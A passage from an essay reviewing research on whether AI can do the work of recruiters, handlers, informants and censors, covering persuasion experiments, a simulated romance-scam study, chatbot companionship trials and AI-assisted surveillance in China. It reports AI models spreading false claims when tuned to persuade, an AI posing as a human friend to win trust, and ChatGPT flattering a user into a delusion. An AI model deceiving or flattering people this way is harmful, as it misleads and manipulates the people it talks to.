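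The gain in the first row came from post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a mass of text. OpenAI presumably did not do it to make GPT-4o more persuasive. The second and third rows come from a method the researchers built to increase persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This is close to what Kokotajlo imagined in 2020. The method made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but it did little for models that were already persuasive.

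Tailoring added surprisingly little, less than one point by any method the researchers tried. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the models in the British experiments had only a person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A recruiter who has spent weeks with someone knows much more, so this is weak evidence about what a companion chatbot could do with months of private conversation.

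Most of the changes that made the model more persuasive also made it state more facts, or at least more things that sounded like facts. Across the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained themselves. Storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and the patient listening that some canvassers use were all less persuasive than facts and evidence.

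Many of the additional claims were wrong. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, or 26 points if they started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be false. The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive.

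People could still use the method to spread a false doctrine, because listeners rarely noticed the errors. Newer experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

In the experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus among economists on subjects they had misunderstood. It was less successful when they thought it was politically biased. A government or sect that openly ran its own chatbot would presumably face the same suspicion from anyone who didn't already trust it.

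### AI against human persuaders

This evidence doesn't show whether AI can replace a good human persuader. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled early comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found no significant overall difference, although the results varied a lot with the model and the type of conversation.

The human persuaders in such studies often had little reason to try hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid theirs for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Volunteers took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, chatted with them and argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders'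 answer 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong.

Claude's advantage over the humans started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. Quiz takers who were confident that Claude had argued for a wrong answer followed its advice less afterward, but they did not become warier of humans who did the same. This finding was exploratory, and wrong answers are easier to catch in a quiz than in politics or religion, where a listener usually can't look up the right answer.

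The 2026 experiments gave humans a much better chance against AI, and the humans lost more clearly. Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people on ten British policy questions, comparing models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with five groups of humans. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved it by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 after eight hours of paid research. This rose to 9.7 after they practiced against the AI and studied their own transcripts, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

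Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. Some of them must have started near the middle of the scale, where a small shift is enough to change sides.

The AI won mainly because it wrote so much so quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. So, at least in writing, AI also gets more persuasion out of each hour of listeners' time (L in the first section's model), whereas hiring more human persuaders does not.

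The advantage may be smaller in speech, since saying 294 words aloud would take about two minutes. The recruiters and cellmates in earlier sections nearly always worked face to face, and these experiments did not compare AI with anyone persuading face to face.

AI also did better at getting people to act. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

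### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect wears off within months. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the shift from a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In Lin's American experiment it was about a third. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue that unauthorized immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. (A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case did just as well.)

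In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

An organization that wanted to keep people persuaded could talk to them again. If each monthly conversation added 13 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survived until the next one, the total would level off at 13/(1 − 0.4), or about 22 points, right after each conversation and fall to about 9 points before the next. This estimate is fairly optimistic, because a second conversation would probably add less than the first once people had heard the best arguments. But someone who got used to agreeing might keep more of the shift each time.

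Researchers have only begun to collect the data that would settle this. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants reported how far their opinion had changed. But the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI, so we can't tell how much opinions would have changed anyway. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, which suggests that a program requiring 200 hours would struggle to keep its participants.

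### What an hour of AI conversation costs

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. The 2026 experiments allow a reasonable estimate of how many tokens an hour of persuasion takes. A typical conversation had six exchanges in 14 minutes, or about 26 an hour. Suppose a word averages 1.33 tokens and the listener types 25 words at a time, as people did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. With 294-word replies, each exchange comes to about 425 tokens, and the model writes about 10,000 tokens in the hour.

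It reads far more than that, because it normally has to reread the conversation before every reply. Over 26 replies, this comes to about 139,000 tokens. Rereading 1,000 tokens of instructions each time brings the total to about 165,000. Prices vary enormously between models, but $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written is a plausible rate for a strong commercial model. At that rate, reading costs $0.83 and writing $0.26, or about $1.10 an hour in total.

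The estimate of four cents per reply seems about right. Chen and colleagues paid around $0.05 for a conversation with five chatbot replies of about 55 words each, or around a cent per reply, and the replies assumed here are five times as long.

The least experienced human persuaders in the 2026 experiments earned £12 (about $16) an hour, roughly 15 times as much. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, presumably well above their normal pay.

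Long relationships are more expensive if the model rereads the whole history before every reply. After 200 hours, the time assumed earlier for one attempt at conversion, that history would be about 2.2 million tokens long. Rereading it would cost nearly $290 an hour by the end and about $144 an hour on average, which is more than most human persuaders would cost. The organization could instead start each hour with a 5,000-token summary of what is known about the person, which adds only $0.65 an hour. The summary would leave some things out, as a handler's notes do, but the full 200 hours would cost about $350, compared with $3,200 for a human at $16 an hour.

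If AI also succeeded in 5% of attempts, like the imaginary handlers in the first section, each convert would take 4,000 hours and cost about $7,000, compared with $64,000 for human labor. Nobody has tested whether AI would succeed that often, or at all.

The price of a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (November 2026) estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Those agents mostly do other work, and anyone using AI to persuade people would have to compete with programmers and other users for the chips. But an hour of chat takes so few tokens that the supply of chatbots is unlikely to limit a wealthy government.

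Replacing a human persuader with AI doesn't reduce the cost of the listener's time. Listeners in the 2026 experiments were also paid about £12 an hour, so an hour with an ordinary human persuader cost £24 in wages. Using AI would cut the persuader's cost by more than 90% but the total by less than half, to a little under £13.

### What a changed vote costs

Chen and colleagues included the cost of finding listeners when they compared chatbots with campaign advertising. They spent about $200 on Meta's platforms advertising for people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. They assumed that each would have the same lasting effect as in their experiment, where about 5 more people in 100 supported the policy five weeks later. This gives $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to take part reduced that to $53,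 and recruiting from a website of paid survey takers reduced it to $48. The model accounted for only 1% or 2% of the cost, so making it cheaper would hardly change these figures.

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with video ads costs $100, which makes chatbots look cheap, but the comparison rests on unequal assumptions. They assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its experimental effect in a real campaign, where people pay less attention, and that the videos would keep only 1%. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about the videos. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of the ads to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated how well the chatbot would work outside the experiment.

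Chatbots were also harder to use at scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta ad, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. A month of video ads could reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes on the 1% assumption, or nearly 300,000 on the median expert's estimate of 14%.

The models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025 and did no better than the videos. Newer models are probably more persuasive. If a campaign pays 50 times as much to find a listener as to run the model, a more persuasive model helps much more than a cheaper one.

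### How far this is from conversion

A 13-point shift might move someone from mild disagreement (45) to mild agreement (58) on a question about public policy. Vincent's captors wanted him to reinterpret his whole life as a crime, and the Unification Church wanted its recruits to give up their jobs and homes. No participant in these experiments was asked to give up more than £1, which they had just received.

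The British researchers chose several of their issues partly because opinion on them was moderate, which left room to measure movement in either direction. Few people base their friendships or identity on an issue like housing policy. The conspiracy experiments come closer to testing beliefs of that kind, since some participants rated their theory as very important to how they saw the world. Those participants' belief still fell by about 8 points on average, so importance alone doesn't prevent people from changing their minds. But they lost nothing by giving up the theory, whereas a member who leaves a sect may lose a spouse and a place to live.

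Participants were also unusually willing to listen. Most had signed up for paid surveys, and in Lin's experiments they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People who would refuse such a conversation may be harder to persuade, and they are the ones an indoctrinator would most need to reach.

In other ways the experiments may understate what AI could do. Participants talked with an unfamiliar chatbot for around ten minutes and then went back to their usual news and friends, much as released prisoners went back to their magazines. Months of contrary information probably reversed some of the effect. A government that controlled the news, or a group that isolated its members from outsiders, might preserve more of it. No ethics committee would let researchers isolate people for months to test this, so better evidence will probably have to come from people who choose to spend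 that long with a chatbot.

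## Can AI win the trust that recruiters and handlers relied on?

Several of Miss Lee's converts were devoted to her before they could accept her doctrine, and a few Soviet prisoners signed depositions largely to protect their interrogators. Argument was only part of what influenced them. Recruiters and handlers also gave people affection, weeks or months of attention, and approval that they could take back. The group cell added several peers who all seemed to agree. The experiments in the last section left most of this out, because participants usually spent about ten minutes with a stranger.

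### A week of friendly messages

Romance-baiting scams depend on this kind of trust. A worker spends weeks becoming a stranger's friend or partner by text, and the operation then steers the stranger into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of them found targets and built up trust, mostly by following scripts. Once a target trusted the worker, senior staff took over to get the money. The share may not hold across the industry, but it suggests that routine friendly conversation takes up most of the labor.

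The researchers then tested whether AI could do that part. For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both were human, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' methods but kept the conversation platonic.

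Volunteers trusted the AI more than the human overall. The difference was clearest in emotional trust and connection, while the difference in perceived reliability could have been due to chance. They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. After learning that one partner was an AI, one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

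The experiment had so few people that those percentages represent just ten volunteers against four. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners chatted as part of their normal jobs, without a real scammer's months of practice or fear of punishment. And because the volunteers had agreed to keep talking, we can't tell how many strangers would have answered a first message. Still, it seems fair to conclude that by 2025 AI could befriend people by text at least as well as a lightly trained person of ordinary motivation, which describes many of the members who hosted guests for the Unification Church.

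Scam operations still relied on people to build trust. In 34 interviews from late 2024 onward, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily to translate, polish and draft messages, but none described AI doing all of the trust-building. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper. This fits the earlier estimate that AI costs about $1.10 an hour, since a worker who is paid almost nothing and handles dozens of chats at once may cost less per hour of conversation.

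A handler also has to get people to confide. Anna Gausen works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* describes a study in which 16,000 people played games of deception with AI. The players had a financial or other incentive to keep a secret if their partner was an AI, yet Gausen rated the systems "superhuman" at extracting it. The result may not carry over to interrogations, where the secret could send someone to prison.

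### Attachment over a month

The largest trial of attachment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), came from the same institute. The researchers made five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

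People became more attached to the warmer versions. On 100-point scales, those who used the warmer versions felt about 10 points better understood than those who used the colder ones, about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. Attachment was strongest with moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off.

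But people enjoyed the warmth less as time went on. After the first session they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. As the weeks passed, they also felt less understood but sadder at parting. About 23% of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. Warmth accounted for a small part of this. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more followed this pattern. Neither emotional health nor social health improved.

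The results seem to only partly favor an AI handler. A recruiter would benefit from people who keep coming back to something they no longer much enjoy. But giving the model a memory of past conversations made little difference to attachment, although people noticed the memory. Tailoring arguments had similarly weak results, so perhaps personal knowledge matters less than human handlers thought when they kept careful files on their targets. Or perhaps a month of short chats is too little for it to matter.

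The trial also found one change in belief. After a month with a warm version, people were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI is actually conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect. The shift is small, and most people have not thought much about the subject, but this is one of the few experimental results in which a relationship with an AI, rather than a short argument, changed a belief.

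In a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported that people who used it more were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and depended on it more emotionally. The researchers did not randomize how long people chatted, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. Most participants were barely attached, with an average dependence score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. A voice designed to be emotionally engaging did not make people more dependent than text did.

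Smaller trials mostly found weak effects too:

- UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of British Columbia with 296 new students. Two weeks of texting a random fellow student made them less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A chatbot designed to be an ideal friend did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.
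- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.
- *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* found that regular friendly chats with AI left people no more dependent on it than keeping a journal did.

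These trials studied average people who chatted with an AI because researchers asked them to. Participants in the British trial spent at most about three and a half hours with their AI over the month, compared with the 200 hours assumed in the first section's model. People who choose a companion and talk to it for hours every day may become far more attached. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with other humans and, through that, lower well-being. That alone doesn't prove that companions cause people to spend less time with friends. But if they do, they weaken the kind of outside ties that kept many people from joining the Unification Church, without anyone telling users to drop their friends.

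### Approval that can be withdrawn

Vincent's cellmates shouted at him until he confessed, then treated him more mildly. For a chatbot to have similar power, people would have to mind losing its approval. They do seem to mind losing the chatbot itself. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* reviews research on people who grieved after a company altered or shut down their AI companion, though it cautions that the evidence does not establish such dependency as a clinical disorder. In the British trial, sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Whoever runs a companion service could presumably use the fear of losing it to influence users.

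Disapproval is harder for a chatbot to use, because many people go to AI to avoid it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human or an AI. They expected more emotional support from the human but also more judgment, and the difference in judgment was larger. Those who then chose the AI expected it to be less judgmental, more discreet and better at giving advice. A chatbot that began to scold them would lose much of its appeal, and they could close it and open another, whereas a prisoner could not leave his group cell.

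Cellmates could also report a man, beat him or delay his release. One participant in a Moscow conformity experiment described the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

### Agreement from several chatbots

One operator could fill a group cell with chatbots that all agree, but whether people would respond to them as they did to cellmates depends on why people conform. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow others because the others might be right, from normative influence, where people conform because they want to be accepted or fear rejection.

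In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The set of arguments was the same however many agents presented it. People felt more pressure from several agents than from one, and changed their opinions more. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and with five, more people rejected the arguments and moved further away from them. The experiment had no human groups, so it can't show whether people would have given in more to humans.

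Other experiments that made that comparison suggest, on the whole, that AI informs as well as people do but exerts less social pressure. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) asked 60 Americans to diagnose imaginary patients with help from human and AI advisers, who were each right two-thirds of the time. Participants used the information from both about equally, but gave human advisers some extra weight that their accuracy did not justify. This extra weight disappeared in a second experiment, in which some advisers were more accurate than others.

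Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, showed 354 South Koreans four opinions on small questions, such as how many blue shapes were in a picture. People moved further toward the same opinions when they were labelled as coming from AI services rather than humans. But people who felt lonely or excluded conformed less to AI, whereas loneliness made no clear difference with humans. This is a problem for the idea of an AI recruiter, because human recruiters did best with people who had few ties. However, counting shapes has little to do with friendship, and a lonely person might respond very differently to an AI companion they had known for months.

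In the Moscow experiment, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six other people, who all gave the answer that most Russians would reject, four of them before the participant's turn. Others heard that answer from recordings they thought were an AI, either with or without a sentence or two of reasons. The supposed AI moved answers about as much as the six people did when it gave reasons, and much less when it didn't.

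Participants also wrote each answer down privately. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons. The six people had mostly produced preference falsification, in which participants said things they didn't believe, while the AI seems to have produced something closer to agreement. If this holds up, a government would do better with a human crowd if it only wants conformity, but might need only a single chatbot with good arguments if it wants belief. I would not rely much on this result yet, because each group had only about 40 people and their answers had no lasting consequences for them.

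Schein thought the cell was effective because it contained peers who had been through the same thing and come out changed. None of these experiments reproduces that. A chatbot can claim a similar past, but only by lying or playing a role. Resembling the person in other ways may still help it persuade them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites experiments in which several AI personas that shared participants' identities made the participants more willing to donate or shifted their bias on social issues.

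### Delusions without a recruiter

Some people have developed consuming beliefs in conversation with chatbots that nobody had set up to convert them. In 2025, Rolling Stone described users who had come to think that a chatbot had awakened or had chosen them for a spiritual mission. The New York Times reported that Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT reassured him. He began to give up the belief after he described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true.

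Brooks averaged 14 hours a day, about as much as Vincent spent in group study, though he was not confined. Cases like this suggest that months of intense attention may not require a prison or a devoted group.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. We can't tell from these estimates how many people became ill because of a chatbot. Roughly 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, so many of the 560,000 would probably have had symptoms anyway. OpenAI would also have missed people whose messages showed no signs of these problems.

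These beliefs took hold without a human persuader. Software supplied hundreds of hours of attention and praise, which Barnes thought were in short supply. But the users mostly supplied the doctrine. Brooks came to believe in his own theory, and others in their own missions, because the chatbot agreed with and elaborated on ideas they already found exciting. A party or sect needs thousands of people to accept the same doctrine, including the parts they dislike, such as giving up money or obeying a leader. An operator might try to steer people in this state toward a fixed creed, but the known cases provide little evidence on whether that would work. People in this state are also a tiny share of users, and nearly everyone else kept their ordinary beliefs despite the same flattery.

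### Knowing that it is an AI, and whose

The volunteers in the scam experiment thought they had made a human friend. People may be less trusting when they know they are talking to an AI. Several studies that Shi and colleagues cite found that people were less satisfied with replies labeled as AI-written and thought them less empathetic. In their own experiments, participants chose a human or an AI partner, and the researchers then randomly gave them either their choice or the other. Everyone knew which they were talking to. Only people who had chosen an AI rated its support above a human's.

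That reluctance seems to fade with use. After five minutes with an AI, people were more willing to choose one again, including those who had asked for a human. Shi and colleagues also analyzed a 28-day, 981-person study with OpenAI, apparently the same trial as Fang's. They found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

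Learning that a partner is an AI probably weakens people's affection for it more than it weakens the force of its arguments. As the last section described, a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories equally well whether people thought it was an AI or a human expert. A recruiter who relies on friendship therefore has more reason to hide the AI than one who relies on evidence. Hiding it for a week is clearly possible, but hiding it for years from thousands of people, who might compare notes or ask to meet, would be much harder. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, although hindsight must have helped.

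People may also distrust whoever runs the chatbot, much as they resisted ChatGPT when they thought it was politically biased. A ministry or sect could hide its connection to the chatbot, as Unification Church recruiters near San Francisco often hid their connection to the church. But the church eventually had to reveal itself because it wanted people to join.

A chatbot's open connection to its sponsor might be an advantage with people who already trust that sponsor. A committed member could welcome a chatbot from their own church that they can turn to with doubts at any hour. So an openly sponsored chatbot seems better suited to keeping members than to recruiting strangers, though keeping members can raise membership just as much.

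### Housing, marriage and standing

Much of what held converts was practical or social and had little to do with conversation. The Unification Church gave its full-time members a home, meals, work and a circle of friends, and many of them found a spouse through it. The Chinese Communist Party could offer a job or an earlier release. A chatbot can promise such things, but providing them takes an organization with buildings, money and members.

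AI also can't give people much social standing. A missionary who wins a convert gains the respect of other believers, and someone who leaves a close congregation may lose the respect of everyone they know. A chatbot's praise doesn't change how a user's neighbors treat them, even if the user values it. Members who dealt with a group mainly through chatbots would have little standing to lose by leaving, so many might drop out.

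An organization could instead use AI for the early stages and people for the later ones, much as scam operations divide the work between junior and senior staff. The Unification Church spent roughly 2,000 hours for each lasting member, including about 600 on first visits to its centers. If chatbots took over all of those visits, the church would save 30% of that time. If they also screened people well enough to halve the number of weekend guests needed for each lasting member, it would save another 350 hours, or nearly half the time in total. Members would still spend the remaining thousand hours or so hosting guests in person.

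## Can AI replace informants and censors?

Watching people is in one respect easier for AI than recruiting them, because a government can read someone's messages without winning their trust. How much easier depends on whether the AI is replacing a censor or an informant. Language models are well suited to the censor's job because it consists of judging material that the authorities or a company already have. They are much less suited to replacing informants, who report things that the authorities or company would otherwise never hear about.

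### Reading instead of matching

Before language models, most automated monitoring looked for something fixed, such as a banned phrase, a face or a phone number. A filter that blocks the word "strike" also blocks messages about bowling, and it misses a message suggesting everyone stay home on Monday. A language model processes the whole conversation and can usually identify the message about a walkout. Its operator can also change the target by rewriting a sentence of instructions, for example from "calls to protest" to "signs that someone is losing faith in local officials." Older software would have needed a new list of words or thousands of labeled examples.

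China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026). Suppose each of them writes 2,000 words of messages and posts a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take 17.5 million people working every day of the year, almost nine times the number of uniformed police in China. At the price assumed earlier, $5 per million tokens, a language model could read it all for about $5 billion a year. By comparison, a Taiwanese research institute that Law cites put China's spending on domestic security at $198.5 billion in 2019. Rereading old messages for context would raise the cost, and using a smaller model for the first pass would lower it, probably by more.

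A rich government could therefore afford to read everything it can collect. Collecting it is easy where companies have to cooperate, as in China, and much harder where users encrypt their messages.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that any good chatbot can now classify text, map who knows whom and write code, all of which are components of working surveillance systems. Russia's Oculus project, for example, uses automated text detection to suppress online content and monitor people who share restricted material. This shows that chatbots have skills useful for surveillance, but not that any government has replaced its analysts with one.

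### What human censors still do

Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, describes how Chinese censorship has changed. In the early days of China's internet, reviewers at government agencies and technology companies read posts and deleted those they objected to. As the number of users grew, WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted AI that scans text, photos and videos in real time and removes or blocks some of them automatically. People still make the final decision on ambiguous cases. The surveillance technology China exports also combines software with human review, according to an analysis of leaked documents that Law cites. The software flags suspicious users and traffic, and analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do.

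In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about "immortality." The message appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from their phone, and the colleague never received it. WeChat also censored the phrase when another user tried it. Law uses this incident to introduce AI-powered censorship. It shows that censorship reaches private chats, but old keyword filters also block particular phrases, so it is weak evidence of how much censorship AI now performs.

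Automated censors also make silly mistakes. Jennifer Pan told Truex about asking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, which section of the Great Wall her relatives should visit. The conversation touched on Mao Zedong, and the app deleted all of it, including the ticket prices. A company can tolerate such mistakes because angering regulators would presumably cause it more trouble than annoying users. The government sets the rules and leaves companies to enforce them, so company employees do much of the remaining human work and aren't included in any count of police or officials.

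How much money AI has saved is unclear. Law doesn't know whether it has significantly reduced the cost of domestic security, and the $198.5 billion estimate is too old to help. Pan pointed out that the models used to sort text are also greatly increasing the amount of it, so sorting might end up costing more. The calculation above suggests that a rich government could probably afford this, because reading even ten times as much text would cost about $50 billion a year, and much less with smaller models. But people still have to review whatever the software can't decide.

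### The shortage of honest examples

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes censorship software worse. The software learns from posts that people have labeled as sensitive or harmless. In a repressive country, people avoid writing sensitive posts or disguise the ones they write, so the software has few good examples of them.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang tested this with 10 million Weibo posts. He scored them using a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, which let him approximate what real censors use. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. Molly Roberts explained to Truex that the software does worst in a crisis, when the government needs it most, because people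 who have kept quiet for years suddenly speak, and the software wasn't trained on anything like what they write.

More data did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped. Yang and a coauthor also warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that democracies supply information valuable for repressive AI. Law is more doubtful that such data helps, because people on Weibo use slang and wordplay that people on Western platforms don't. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't learn coded language from their posts.

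Yang's argument probably applies less to language models than to the software he tested. A language model has been trained on a very large amount of political writing from other countries and periods, and it can follow written instructions without labeled examples. It would often recognize a call to protest phrased in a new way, but it would miss a new code word until it had enough context to infer the meaning. The blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in November 2022 would have been even harder to recognize. But once one censor understood what they meant, that censor could add a one-sentence instruction telling the model to look for them. The government would need only a few alert people for this work, which once required many.

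Self-censorship is a bigger obstacle to replacing informants than to replacing censors. A censor only needs people to keep quiet, but an informant has to find out what they think, and a model can't find an opinion that nobody has written down.

### Does facial recognition save police work?

The best evidence on whether monitoring technology saves labor concerns facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared police purchases of facial recognition in China with 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands and threats. They couldn't simply check whether places with more of the technology had less unrest, because police bought more of it after unrest.

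They used the weather instead. When there was unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether it would also break out in a given place. The same sort of weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in the two combined reduced it by half.

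Cameras alone made no clear difference, probably because they produce far more footage than anyone has time to watch. If so, AI software made up for a shortage of labor. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police also made no clear difference. The data on incidents came from news reports, which censorship might distort, although the researchers argue that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest.

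Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. In the paper's appendix, hiring falls by 0.072 standard deviations for each standard deviation of purchases. That is about six fewer officers, or 10%, in an average prefecture (a unit of local government), which hired 59 a year. The estimate is shaky because it passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance. The hiring data also look incomplete, since 59 officers in each of the study's 344 prefectures would be only about 20,000 a year for a force of 2 million.

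Facial recognition seems to have saved some police labor, but not much. It replaced some patrolling and created some work for people who analyze its output. This is compatible with Pei's view that technology supplements China's watchers, at least for the technology of that period.

### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in northwestern China, automated monitoring created a lot of work. Since late 2016, the government has subjected the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass detention and forced indoctrination. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that as many as a million people were in camps. One of the main surveillance systems there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), combines data from many sources and flags people as suspicious. Police and other officials communicate with it through a phone app.

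According to a leaked document, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training," which meant the camps, and held 706 on criminal charges. They put 2,096 under surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain another 5,508.

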